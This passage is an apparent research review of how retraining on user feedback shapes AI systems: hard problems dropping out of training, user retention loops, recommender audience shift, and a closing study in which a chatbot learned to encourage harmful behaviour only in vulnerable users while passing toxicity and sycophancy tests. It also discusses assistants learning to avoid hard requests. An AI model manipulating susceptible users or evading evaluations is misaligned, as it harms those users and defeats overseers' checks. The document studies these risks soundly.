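The τ²-bench runs judged by the true outcome most closely resemble drift toward easy cases, because every training example was a real success. The models trained only with airline and retail customers, but the test also included telecom customers.

| Exam tasks | Practised? | 1.7B model, day 0 to day 30 | 0.6B model, day 0 to day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Yes | 28% → 35% | 32% → 32% |
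| Retail | Yes | 11% → 6% | 5% → 5% |
| Telecom | No | 32% → 10% | 32% → 12% |

Retail had more than twice as many training tasks as airline, but airline conversations supplied 72% of the larger model's training examples and 77% of the smaller model's, because the models already succeeded more often on airline tasks.

A rough calculation shows how the imbalance could grow. Suppose 10 of each day's 30 conversations are with airline customers and 20 with retail customers, and the 1.7B model succeeds as often in practice as in the exam. At its day-0 success rates, it would get 2.8 airline lessons and 2.2 retail lessons a day, so 56% would come from airline. At its day-30 rates, it would get 3.5 airline lessons and 1.2 retail lessons, so 74% would come from airline. As the model gets better at airline tasks relative to retail ones, a larger share of its lessons comes from airline tasks, even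 though nothing rewards it for neglecting retail.

But the experiment is too small to establish that this happened. Each airline task is worth 5 points in the exam and each retail task 2.5, and Kongsilp treats changes under about 10 points as noise. Both the airline gain and the retail loss are smaller than that, although all three runs of the larger model ended at 35% on airline.

The evidence for the telecom loss is firmer. Scores fell in all six runs, by more than 10 points in four of them, and three ended between 0% and 3%. Since the models never practised telecom, this looks like forgetting rather than uneven learning. We can't tell whether the imbalance between airline and retail lessons caused it, because any month of nightly retraining might have done the same. Kongsilp didn't include a τ²-bench condition without training, which would have shown how much exam scores vary by chance.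 A condition with equal numbers of airline and retail lessons would be even more informative.

The results don't show learned avoidance, but the model could have learned it from the airline lessons. In the original τ-bench, an agent could pass many airline tasks by doing nothing. If many of the airline lessons here were correct refusals, imitating them could have made the model refuse retail customers too, whose tasks take between 4 and 16 correct actions. We can't check this because Kongsilp doesn't report how many lessons were refusals or whether the model began attempting fewer retail tasks.

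### Problems that give no signal

Developers of larger models usually train them on failures as well as successes, particularly in mathematics, where a program can check each answer. This avoids some of the trouble above, since the check is reliable and a refusal scores the same as a wrong answer. However, hard problems can still drop out of training.

Because GRPO scores each response against its group's average, a problem produces no update if every response fails. With $N$ responses and a chance of success $p$, the probability that the group contains both successes and failures is

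$$1 - p^N - (1-p)^N$$

With eight responses to a problem, the chance of getting at least one success and one failure is 99% if the model solves the problem half the time, 57% if it solves it 10% of the time, and 8% if it solves it 1% of the time. Very easy problems drop out too, but the model has little left to learn from them.

In *Cog-DRIFT*, Chen, Prasad and colleagues (2026) trained two models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2-3B, on problems that Qwen3-4B had failed in all 64 attempts. After ordinary GRPO, Llama 3.2-3B still scored 0% on such problems, and its average across six tests fell from 13.2% to 9.9%. Qwen3-4B reached 6.4% on the hard problems, but its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 46.9% to 31.9%, though its score on a set of science questions rose.

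Chen and colleagues got better results by first making the problems easier, rewriting them as multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank questions, and returning to the original wording as the model improved. This raised success on the hard problems to 10.1% for Qwen and 8.6% for Llama, without the fall in 2024 AIME scores. Of the 8,922 problems that Qwen had always failed, they kept only the 958 for which a stronger model's usual answer matched the answer key. Some of the others were incomplete or referred to missing figures, so more practice on them wouldn't have helped.

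Missing updates don't fully explain slow progress on hard problems. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (Chakma, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) re-examined problems that earlier researchers had called "unlearnable" because a model sometimes solved them but barely improved. A 0.5B model did improve on these problems, at about a third of the rate for those labelled learnable. The "unlearnable" problems produced an average of 2.1 usable updates each per training run, compared with 3.1 for the learnable problems and 5.3 for the easy ones. But 22% of the "unlearnable" problems produced at least as many updates as the average learnable one, and the model still improved slowly on them. The cause of this uneven learning remains unknown.

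The label "hard" is unreliable when it rests on a few attempts. Chakma and colleagues followed the earlier researchers' rule and excluded 218 problems that earned no reward in at least one training run. When the model later made 128 attempts at each problem, it solved 116 of the 218 at least once. An operator who gives up on requests that have never succeeded could therefore give up on many that the model can sometimes handle.

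Training on some problems can also lower a model's performance on others. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) calls this negative interference and finds that training concentrates on the problems a model already solves often. As a remedy, it proposes training only on problems with low success rates.

### Does giving hard problems more weight help?

A less drastic remedy keeps all the problems but changes how much each one counts. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each group's update by $(1-\hat p)^\gamma$, where $\hat p$ is the share of correct responses and $\gamma$ is usually 0.5. Heckel and colleagues go further with asymmetric prompt weighting. In their simplest version, a wrong response always scores −1, and a correct response scores more when correct responses are rarer (15 if it is the only correct one out of 16). The table compares how strongly each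 method pushes the model from wrong responses toward correct ones.

| Correct responses out of 16 | GRPO | F-GRPO ($\gamma = 0.5$) | Asymmetric weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

F-GRPO gives easy problems less weight than GRPO does, but it doesn't give hard problems more. Problems the model always fails still produce no updates. With asymmetric weighting, they do produce updates, but because there are no correct responses to favour, the updates can only make the sampled wrong answers less likely.

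Plyusov and colleagues focused mainly on correct solutions that a model rarely finds. Suppose half of a model's responses to a problem are correct, and 5% of all its responses are correct and use an unusual method. A group of two responses has a 45% chance of producing an update without containing the unusual method. The chance is 66% with eight responses and 19% with 32. Such updates can make the common methods more likely and the unusual one less likely.

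Before training, Qwen2.5-7B solved 10.9% of problems from six mathematics sets in a single attempt and 70.5% at least once in 256 attempts. GRPO with eight responses per group raised the single-attempt rate to 37.3% but lowered the 256-attempt rate to 64.1%. The 256-attempt rate was 75.0% with two responses per group and 70.1% with 32, so the middle group size did worst on this measure, which is consistent with the calculation. The fall from 70.5% to 64.1% is better evidence of forgetting than slow progress would be, because the original model could sometimes solve problems that the trained model no longer solved in 256 attempts.

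F-GRPO with eight responses brought 256-attempt success back up to 70.3% and raised single-attempt success slightly, to 38.6%. Across three models and three training methods, 256-attempt success always rose, by 3.9 points on average, though by only 0.3 points in one case. Much of the benefit may come from smaller updates, since ordinary GRPO reached 69.2% when Plyusov and colleagues lowered its learning rate to match. Another method, which changes the rewards for individual responses, reached 73.8% with 256 attempts, but its single-attempt success was slightly lower than F-GRPO's.

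Asymmetric weighting helped most when the model started with almost no ability. Heckel and colleagues trained a 3B model on arithmetic puzzles that it initially solved 2.5% of the time. GRPO raised this to about 74%, and the asymmetric versions raised it to about 80%. The gain shrank when they ignored problems with no correct responses. The advantage was smaller in a separate experiment on grade-school mathematics, where the model started at 1.3%. In that experiment, they had to ignore problems with no correct responses for the first 50 to 100 updates, because those problems would otherwise have dominated training.

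The extra weight made no meaningful difference to models that had already learned to reason through other training. On one mathematics set, every method raised success from 38% to between 53% and 56%. Heckel and colleagues note that, late in training, few of these problems had success rates just above zero, the range in which the extra weight had helped with the puzzles. They also tried training only on correct responses while keeping the extra weight for hard puzzles. This did significantly worse, so the incorrect responses seem to have contained useful information.

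None of these mathematics experiments tests for learned avoidance, because a model can't gain anything by declining a problem. Using the same asymmetric weighting in a customer-support service could give the assistant an incentive to avoid hard requests. If every attempt to settle a disputed bill failed and scored −1, and handoffs and needless questions were left out of the training data, the extra weight meant to help with hard requests would train the assistant to stop attempting them.

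## How does a service lose the users it serves badly?

In Kongsilp's experiments, new tasks arrived every day no matter how badly the model had done the day before. A real service depends on people coming back, and the people it fails are often the most likely to leave. If the operator then retrains the model on data from those who stay, the next version may suit the people who left even less.

### A model of who stays

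Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, turned this loop into a mathematical model. They divide users into groups and measure how badly the service does for each one by its average loss, a score that is lower when the answers are better. If group $k$ has $\lambda_k$ users this period and an average loss of $R_k$, its size next period is

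$$\lambda_k' = \lambda_k\,\nu(R_k) + b_k$$

The function $\nu$ gives the share of users who stay at a given loss, and $b_k$ is the number of newcomers. After each period the operator trains a new model to minimise the average loss over everyone present, without knowing who belongs to which group.

Small differences in retention can produce large differences in group size over time. Suppose 100 people with billing disputes join a service each month. If 80% of the group stay from one month to the next, its size settles at $100/(1-0.8) = 500$. If 90% stay, it settles at 1,000.

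### Why an even split can be unstable

Hashimoto and colleagues illustrate the danger with two groups of equal size. The right answer is −1 for one group and +1 for the other, but the model must give everyone the same number, $\theta$. A user's loss is the squared distance between $\theta$ and that user's right answer. The best compromise is $\theta = 0$, which gives both groups a loss of 1. If the share of users who stay is $e^{-\text{loss}}$, both groups keep about 37% of their users, and equal numbers of newcomers replace the rest.

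Suppose chance raises the +1 group's share to 51%. The answer with the lowest average loss is the mean, which moves to 0.02. The +1 group's loss falls to 0.96, and the other group's rises to 1.04. As a result, 38.3% of the +1 group stay, compared with 35.3% of the other group. Once the newcomers arrive, the +1 group has about 51.1% of users. Its lead has grown by about 10%, and the next round of training will enlarge it again.

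More generally, for two groups of equal size and equal loss, the even split is unstable if

$$\rho > \frac{1-\nu(R)}{-\nu'(R)/2}$$

Here $\rho$ measures how strongly a change in the groups' shares alters their losses after retraining. In the example, moving the answer changes the two losses at rates of 2 and −2, and the curvature of the average loss is 2, so $\rho = (2^2 + 2^2)/2 = 4$. On the right, $1-\nu(R)$ is the share of users that newcomers replace each period, and this replacement pulls the split back towards even. The term $-\nu'(R)$ is how sharply retention falls as loss rises. The right side is $2(1-e^{-1})/e^{-1} \approx 3.4$, which is less than 4, so any small lead grows.

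The only other resting points are −1 and +1. If the model ends up at +1, the other group has a loss of 4, and the service keeps fewer than 2% of that group's users each period. The average loss falls throughout, so an operator who tracked only the average would think the service was improving. When one group has a share $p$ of the users, the average loss is $4p(1-p)$. It drops from 1 at an even split to 0.64 at 80–20, while the smaller group's loss rises to 2.56.

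*Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example that starts with a 70–30 split between two groups. In each round, the smaller group's share falls by a tenth of the difference in loss between the groups, and the larger group's share rises by the same amount. The split becomes 74–26, then about 79–21, and the smaller group disappears within about six rounds. In the model of Hashimoto and colleagues, the smaller group never disappears completely, because newcomers keep arriving and finding that the service doesn't suit them.

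These examples are deliberately harsh in that no single answer suits both groups. A language model can give different people different answers if their requests reveal what they need, which makes $\rho$ smaller. Users may also be more patient than the examples assume. If retention in the first example responded half as strongly to loss, the right side would be about 6.9 and the even split would be stable.

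### Giving more weight to badly served users

Minimising the average gives a group less influence as it shrinks. Hashimoto and colleagues propose distributionally robust optimisation, which trains the model for the least favourable mix of users within a set distance of the current mix. The operator has to choose the smallest group size worth protecting, but doesn't need to know who is in the group. In practice, the training program sets a threshold $\eta$ and minimises

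$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(\ell - \eta,\ 0)^2\right]$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one request. Requests with a loss below the threshold have no effect. With a threshold of 1, a request with a loss of 3 counts four times as much as one with a loss of 2.

Suppose 90% of users need the answer +1 and 10% need −1. Minimising the average loss gives an answer of 0.8, with losses of 0.04 for the majority and 3.24 for the minority. With a threshold of 0.9, robust training gives an answer of about 0.04, with losses of 0.92 and 1.08. The minority's loss falls by about two-thirds, but the majority's rises more than twentyfold. The size of that increase depends on how much the two groups' needs conflict.

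The conflict was mild when Hashimoto and colleagues tried the method on text autocompletion. They trained ten bigram models, which predict each word from the one before it, on about 366,000 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. Each model used one of five mixes of the two dialects and one of two training methods. Then 1,000 online workers each retyped ten tweets in one dialect with help from one model, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using it.

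The researchers used these answers to simulate how the two groups of users would grow or shrink. Compared with ordinary training, robust training raised the minority group's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 0.7 to 0.85. Satisfaction and retention fell only slightly for the Standard American English group. If those retention rates held and newcomers arrived at a steady rate, the service would eventually have twice as many minority users under robust training, because the fraction who leave would halve from 0.3 to 0.15.

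But nobody in the study left a service. After ten tweets, the workers reported what they would do, and the researchers had assigned each of them a dialect that may not have been their own. The workers' comments also suggested that they valued help with slang more than help with common words, so their satisfaction didn't follow the training loss exactly. A retention model based on that loss could therefore misjudge who would leave.

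A more basic weakness is that a high loss can come from bad data. Robust training gives extra weight to a mislabelled outcome or an unintelligible request, just as it does to a neglected user. The Qwen Team found that many never-solved programming tasks were defective, which suggests that this would happen often. A customer who never confirms that anything helped would also get extra weight, which would add noise to training without improving any answer. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately create high-loss cases that look like a minority group, and they leave open whether a method can both protect unknown groups and resist bad data.

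Robust training also doesn't guarantee a stable service. In simulations by Hashimoto and colleagues, it kept the groups balanced where ordinary training let one shrink. But Jin and colleagues show that, under more general conditions, standard robust reweighting can prevent repeated retraining from settling at all.

### Why equal treatment may not stop the decline

An operator who does know which group each user belongs to could impose a fairness rule instead. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, studied this for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. The decision-maker minimises average error subject to a rule, and people are more likely to leave when the decisions about their group are less accurate. Zhang and colleagues compared four rules:

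- Both groups face the same cut-off score.
- Both have the same approval rate.
- Both have the same rate of wrong approvals among unqualified people.
- Both have the same average loss.

Only the last rule keeps the groups' shares steady. Under the others, the decision-maker still has some freedom in where to set the cut-offs, and uses it to suit whichever group is larger. Zhang and colleagues prove that under these conditions, once a group's share starts to fall, it keeps falling towards a limit. If $\beta_a$ and $\beta_b$ are the numbers of newcomers and $\pi_a$ and $\pi_b$ are the final retention rates, the ratio of group $a$ to group $b$ ends up at

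$$\frac{\beta_a}{\beta_b}\cdot\frac{1-\pi_b}{1-\pi_a}$$

If two groups gain equal numbers of newcomers, but one retains 90% of its users and the other 80%, the first ends up twice as large as the second. If the groups have equal losses, their retention rates are the same, so the ratio of their sizes stays at $\beta_a/\beta_b$, the ratio of their newcomers.

A support company could make the same mistake by requiring its assistant to attempt the same percentage of password resets and billing disputes. The assistant could comply by attempting 95% of each, while completing most of the resets and settling few of the disputes. People with disputes would still leave faster, because they care whether the bill gets settled. A rule protects a group only if it equalises whatever makes people leave, which the operator may not know. Even then, it preserves only the groups' shares of users, and both groups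 could shrink if the service failed everyone equally often.

The evidence for these results is mathematical, supported by simulations. Zhang and colleagues also trained classifiers on a public dataset of people's incomes, but the dataset doesn't record departures, so they had to assume how people would leave.

### When users can go elsewhere

The analysis so far has assumed that people who leave a service do not join another. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2024) models competing services that each retrain on their own users, while people shift towards whichever service works better for them. Dean and colleagues prove that if the market returns to an outcome after a small disturbance, that outcome is segmented, with each group using a single service.

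For the two groups that need −1 and +1, one service can answer −1 and the other +1, so nobody has any loss. A single service could at best give both groups a loss of 1. Each service's own records would show the same departure of half its users as in the single-service case, even though everyone would be better off.

Dean and colleagues conclude that more services lead to better outcomes. Under mild assumptions, the division of users with the lowest total loss is stable, but others may be stable too. They assume that there are no more services than groups, so a small group may have to share a service that mainly suits others. Their proofs treat the losses as known exactly, and they illustrate the results with a simulation based on real data.

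They suggest that language models could specialise in this way. If one model is better at creative writing and another at homework questions, each may receive more of the requests it already handles well. A group in their model can also be a type of task, so one person might use several services. Being able to choose between services is less useful to someone with a disputed bill, who can't take it to another company's assistant.

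### Does losing hard users flatter the average?

In the earlier example, a support assistant's closure rate rose from 60% to 70% when half the customers with disputes left. That example didn't include new customers, and a rise is less certain once they are counted.

As before, the assistant settles 90% of password problems and 30% of disputes. Suppose it has 500 customers of each kind, each customer makes one request a month, and half of those whose request fails then leave. The service loses 25 customers with password problems and 175 with disputes each month. If the same number of each kind join, it stays at 1,000 customers with a 60% closure rate.

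In general, let $B$ be the number of newcomers, $N$ the number of customers, $\bar q$ the average success rate and $c$ the share of failed customers who leave. When the service is steady, arrivals equal departures:

$$B = cN(1-\bar q) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \bar q = 1 - \frac{B}{cN}$$

If $B$ and $c$ don't change, the long-run average can rise only if $N$ rises. In the long run, as many people leave because of failures as arrive, so the number of failures per month is fixed, at 400 in this example. With the same number of failures, having fewer customers means a lower success rate. This remains true if the groups differ in patience, provided that each group's departures are proportional to its failures and its number of newcomers stays the same.

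So if the assistant stops settling disputes altogether, the service eventually shrinks to 850 customers and its closure rate falls to 53%. Under these assumptions, driving away hard users doesn't help the service in the long run. The table shows what happens when an assumption fails or the operator checks the results too early.

| Situation | Customers counted | Closure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 60% |
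| Assistant stops settling disputes: first month | 1,000 | 45% |
| Assistant stops settling disputes: long run | 850 | 53% |
| Answers stay the same, but half as many people with disputes join | 750 | 70% |
| Answers stay the same, but the operator counts only customers who remain at the end of the month | 800 | 75% |

During the transition, the closure rate rises from 45% to 53% while the service loses 150 customers. An operator who began measuring just after the change would see only improvement. Even a comparison with the starting point would show only about half of the damage, because the customers who left are no longer counted.

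Falling arrivals can produce the same figures as the original example. If people with disputes hear that the assistant is useless and half of them never sign up, the service ends up with 250 such customers and a 70% closure rate. In the last row, the rate rises without any change to the service, because leaving out the 200 people who gave up turns 600 successes out of 1,000 (60%) into 600 out of 800 (75%).

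The result can also fail if departures aren't proportional to failures. Suppose each customer makes three requests a month and leaves only if all three fail. About 34% of customers with disputes then leave each month, and almost none of those with password problems. If the assistant stops settling disputes, all three requests always fail, so each newcomer with a dispute stays for just one month. Even with steady arrivals, the service shrinks to about 670 customers, and serving hard users worse permanently raises its closure rate to 67%.

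### When a short test points the wrong way

Companies usually judge a change with an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares the results. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) shows how such a test can mislead when the mix of users hasn't had time to adjust.

Ma's recommender has two segments of users, with recommendation quality of 0.75 for one and 0.25 for the other. A user's chance of leaving in each period is $(1-q)(1-e)$, where $q$ is the quality and $e$ is a hidden trait, either 0.75 or 0.25. Users with the higher $e$ are more likely to stay. In the worked example, newcomers divide equally among the four combinations of segment and trait. A new algorithm then raises quality for the badly served segment to about 0.44 and lowers it for the well-served segment to about 0.70. The table gives the number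 of users in multiples of one period's newcomers.

| | Before | During the test | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users in the badly served segment | 25% | 25% | 35% |
| Average quality | 0.625 | 0.637 | 0.611 |
| Users leaving per period | 14.1% | 13.6% | 14.6% |
| Number of users | 7.11 | 7.11 | 6.86 |

The test shows higher quality and fewer departures, but both get worse in the long run. The badly served segment's departure rate falls by a quarter, so the segment eventually grows from 1.78 to 2.37. The well-served segment's departure rate rises by about 19%, so it shrinks from 5.33 to 4.49. This loss is larger than the other segment's gain but takes longer to appear, because well-served users tend to stay a long time. The total number of users rises for two periods and doesn't fall below its old level until the seventh.

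The change in this example helped the hard users, and the average fell partly because more of them stayed. In the same model, a change that hurts the hard users and helps the others can lower average quality in the test but raise it later. Suppose an algorithm lowers quality for the badly served segment from 0.25 to 0.15 and raises it for the other from 0.75 to 0.77. Average quality falls to 0.615 in the test, but in the long run it rises to 0.638 and the number of users grows to 7.37, while the badly served segment shrinks from 1.78 to 1.57.

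Ma proves that average quality and the number of users rise or fall together in the long run, as in the derivation above. But a company could improve both by giving hard users worse recommendations, as long as it gained enough easy users.

The model is theoretical and assumes that people arrive at a constant rate. Ma points out that many real systems change too often to settle. A company might then keep releasing changes that look good for a few weeks without ever seeing their long-run effects.

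### Who leaves real recommenders?

Field studies have examined parts of this process, but none of those below follows a group from poor service, through departure, to a retrained model that serves it worse. The clearest pattern comes from services that match people with each other. Wantedly Visit, a Japanese job platform, shows recruiters a ranked list of candidates they can contact. It used to rank candidates by their predicted chance of a match, which produced many matches in total but favoured people who were already likely to get them. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (Ute, Ichimura and Saito, 2026) found that users with very few recent matches were much more likely to leave, while extra matches for successful users made little difference to retention.

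*Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (Kishimoto, Takehi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern among men and women on a large online dating platform, where the first few matches mattered most. Neither finding proves that a lack of matches drives people away. Someone who has lost interest may neglect their profile and ignore messages, and so get few matches before leaving anyway.

Ute and colleagues tested this in a four-week live experiment in late 2025. They moved candidates up the rankings if recruiters had contacted them fewer than three times recently, unless a match looked unlikely. About 3,000 recruiters saw the adjusted rankings and a similar number saw the old ones. The odds that a candidate would leave were about 4% lower with the adjusted rankings (an odds ratio of 0.957), but this difference could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.13$).

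The design may have hidden part of any effect, because many candidates appeared in both kinds of ranking. Among those who appeared in only one, the odds ratio was 0.948, but this smaller comparison was also inconclusive. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that helping underserved users keeps them. There was also no sign that the help made companies more likely to leave or reduced matches. The estimated number of matches was 5.4% higher, again within the range of chance. Kishimoto and colleagues also designed a ranking method to improve retention, and it worked in simulations based partly on the dating data, but they didn't test it on live users.

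A much larger experiment shows that a poor fit can reduce how much people use a service. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, worked with an Indian video platform similar to TikTok. For 2 million randomly chosen users, the platform replaced the personalised feed, which aimed to maximise time spent, with randomly selected posts. Another 6 million kept the usual feed. Over a month, the users shown random posts spent 35% less time on the platform.

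Kalra divided users into five groups by the share of "toxic" posts, such as those attacking minorities, in their earlier feeds. The fifth with the most toxic feeds viewed 23% fewer posts, the largest drop of any group, and reported spending more time on other apps. Their logins fell by about as much as everyone else's, so most of them seem to have used the platform less rather than left it. The fifth with the least toxic feeds didn't view fewer posts, although their feeds had changed more than those of people in the middle. A worse match between feed and taste therefore doesn't reduce everyone's use equally.

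This experiment removed engagement optimisation and so shows which users the optimisation helps to keep. On this platform, they included the people who watched the most hateful material. Losing users whom a system serves badly isn't always harmful, although it was expensive for the platform.

Evidence from Spotify suggests a slower way to lose people. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) studied about 850,000 subscribers who had never streamed a podcast there. They compared recommending podcasts popular among people of the same age, sex and country with recommending podcasts based on each person's music history. The personal recommendations raised podcast streams by 28.9%, but variety was 11.5% lower among people who streamed at least one podcast.

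An earlier observational study of Spotify found that people with more varied listening were less likely to leave. Neither study tested whether the recommendations would eventually lead users to leave, though the two results together raise that possibility. Variety may also have fallen partly because the recommendations changed who was streaming podcasts. Most of the extra streams came from people who would otherwise have streamed nothing, and someone who tries one or two podcasts has little chance to show varied tastes.

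Engagement figures can also miss growing dissatisfaction if they count every viewed item as a success. Surveys in *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) linked tolerating unwanted recommendations to lower loyalty. In live tests on a commercial video platform, treating such tolerance as a warning sign improved retention, which is better evidence than the surveys alone that these users were at risk of leaving.

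LinkedIn looked for uneven effects across thousands of its own experiments. *Fairness through Experimentation* (2020) reports that changes with no effect on average engagement often helped some members and hurt others, usually unintentionally. In one experiment, sending new members one or two notifications in their first week mainly helped those at the highest risk of dropping off. Improvements to speed and reliability also helped the least engaged members most, perhaps because they had slower phones or connections. Some people who seem uninterested in a service may use it less because it is slow for them.

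## Can a learning system gain by changing its own audience?

In the retention models above, people left because the service worked poorly for them, and training never rewarded the system for their leaving. But a change in audience can raise a system's score, and some training procedures reinforce whatever caused the increase.

Suppose an operator scores a news recommender on how well it predicts which article a reader will click. The score rises if the recommender makes better predictions, but also if hard-to-predict readers leave or the remaining readers develop more predictable tastes. Krueger and colleagues call either change in the audience auto-induced distributional shift if the recommender causes it. Many changes have other causes. According to *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026), the requests that people send to language models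 vary naturally over time and between places and groups of users.

### When can a learner act on the incentive?

A recommender that learns from one click at a time normally can't learn to drive readers away, because its reward doesn't reflect their later departures, just as the support assistant's reward didn't reflect later cancellations. Even if training let it learn from those departures, it might not start driving readers away. Working out which articles do so may be too difficult, or better predictions may raise its score more.

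Krueger and colleagues tested whether changing the training procedure could reveal an incentive without changing the score. They used population-based training, in which many learners train side by side. At regular intervals, the program replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and slightly varies training settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still trains only on its immediate score.

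The first experiments were two very simple tests. In one, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. However, predicting more than 0.5 for one number fixes the other at exactly zero in the next step. If both numbers have a variance of 1, a prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes 1 from it in the next step.

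In the other test, the learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns 0.5 more than cooperating in the current step but lowers the next reward by 1. A learner that always defects averages −0.5 per step, compared with 0 for always cooperating. The researchers told the learners to maximise only the current reward, so they were supposed to defect.

Ordinary learners almost always behaved as intended in both tests. With population-based training, learners often sacrificed their current score for a later gain, especially when the population was large and copying was frequent. No learner had to plan ahead for this to happen, because a learner that had recently made the sacrifice was in a better position when the program compared scores, so the program copied it.

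However, short-sighted training alone wasn't a complete safeguard. Krueger and colleagues also tested Q-learning, which estimates the reward for each action, without copying. In 10 of 30 runs, the learner ended up cooperating most of the time. A learner that usually cooperates mostly sees the rewards for cooperating when it has already cooperated earlier, so it overestimates the reward for cooperating. The learner ended up mostly cooperating only when the researchers set up its first move and memory in a particular way.

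The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. When a learner makes a sacrifice, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit, so the sacrifice no longer improves the first learner's ranking. This brought behaviour close to normal in both tests. The main exception was a small population with copying after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

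### A simulated news service

The same researchers then simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step, a reader arrives, the recommender chooses the top article, and the reader clicks on something. The more readers of that type like the top article, the more often they visit in future. Seeing the article also increases their interest in similar ones.

Each experiment used 20 learners, and the researchers ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without. The learners started with identical audiences. In the trials with copying, the program compared accuracy every ten steps.

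Copying made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made the mix of readers change faster and their interests change faster and further. Within a few hundred steps, the audience had typically narrowed to a single type of reader.

Some of this could be a by-product of faster learning, since a more accurate recommender shows people more of what they like, which brings them back. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared learners at the same accuracy. Copying was associated with larger changes in the audience and its interests when accuracy was above 60%, and with smaller changes when it was below 60%. They concluded that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive.

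The simulation shows that a new selection procedure can speed up audience change without any change to the score. The results held only when the types of reader started out about equally common and the audience changed faster than readers' interests did. Because the researchers built audience change into the simulation, it can't show how often real recommenders change their audiences.

Context swapping failed here. It barely affected how the audience changed when the program copied learners, and it mainly slowed learning when the program didn't copy them. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this environment because, once the copies of the service have attracted different readers, a recommendation that works in one copy may be wrong in another.

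### From single replies to whole releases

Chatbot companies often have a similar arrangement, with training based only on short-term results inside a longer selection process. *CharacterFlywheel* describes Meta's social chat system, which trains on fixed pieces of conversation and scores only the final reply, so training can't directly reward a reply for bringing the user back next week. But Meta also tests each new version on real users for seven days, typically giving it 10% of traffic and comparing it with another 10% on the current version.

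The tests use two measures of success. Engagement breadth is the average share of days on which users in the test were active. Engagement depth is the average amount of activity among users who were active at all. Seven of the eight versions that Meta deployed after the public launch improved both, raising breadth by up to 8.8% and depth by up to 19.4%.

Both measures can rise even as some users leave. Suppose 50 enthusiasts use a chatbot four days a week and send 80 messages each, while 50 casual users come on one day and send 10. With a new version, the enthusiasts come on five days and send 100 messages, but ten casual users stop coming. Breadth, averaged over all 100 original users, rises from 2.5 days to 2.9, and depth rises from 45 messages per active user to 60. A company that looked only at these averages would release the new version, although it had lost a fifth of its casual users.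 Meta's gains could just as well have come from every kind of user.

For such a process to select a different audience over time, four things must hold:

- The candidate versions differ in which users they keep or attract.
- Those differences affect the release score before the test ends.
- Later versions inherit whatever made the winner different.
- Other checks, such as safety tests or staff objections, don't block the winner.

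Which audience changes raise a system's score depends on what the company measures. If it measures average satisfaction among current users, losing dissatisfied people directly raises the score. If it measures return visits among everyone in the test, each lost user lowers the score, so a version that drives some people away can outscore another only by keeping more of the others.

That could build up over several releases. Suppose half of a chatbot's users want companionship and half want information. The company tests each new version on its existing users and releases it if a larger share of them return.

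| Version | Companionship users who return | Information users who return | Average with equal groups | Average after one period of version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 40% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| B | 60% | 25% | 42.5% | 49.7% |
| C | 65% | 15% | 40.0% | 50.3% |

Version B beats version A. After one period of version B, companionship users make up 71% of those who remain ($60/85$). Version C now beats version B, though it would have lost with the original audience. Newcomers would slow this process, and testing each version only on newcomers would prevent it, as long as the same kinds of people kept arriving.

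Random assignment gives some protection, much as context swapping does. In the news simulation, each learner kept the audience it had shaped. In a live test, both versions draw on the same pool of users, so neither can outscore the other by having an easier audience, even if its predecessor drove away difficult people. But the pool still reflects earlier releases, which is why version C wins in the example.

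An audience can influence later versions through the training data as well as through the model. Meta found that training on conversations from its latest version, rather than from earlier ones, led to 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. This is a good reason to use recent data, but it also means that the people a release attracts help shape the next one.

Meta partly controlled this by adjusting its training samples to match either current traffic or preset targets. Matching current traffic passes on any change in the audience to the training data, while a preset target can keep a shrinking group represented. The company also found that when it chose conversations with low average reward scores, to practise on difficult ones, it got four times too many role-play and romantic conversations. These tended to be longer, and the reward model gave longer conversations lower scores. So the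 mix of training data can change without anyone deciding to favour a particular group.

### Can a model learn which users to exploit?

A model can learn to treat users very differently even when it is trained on ratings of only one or two replies at a time. Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) by repeatedly training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about problems such as a temptation to take drugs. Some users gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behaviour, while the others rated it more sensibly.

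Each conversation began with a description of the user, and the descriptions of vulnerable users implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice. The result didn't depend on telling the model that the vulnerable users were gullible.

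Such a small group hardly affects the average rating, but the model can still learn from it because training compares possible replies to the same user, as in the fixed-request case. The group's small size also made the problem hard to detect. With 2% vulnerable users, the trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily).

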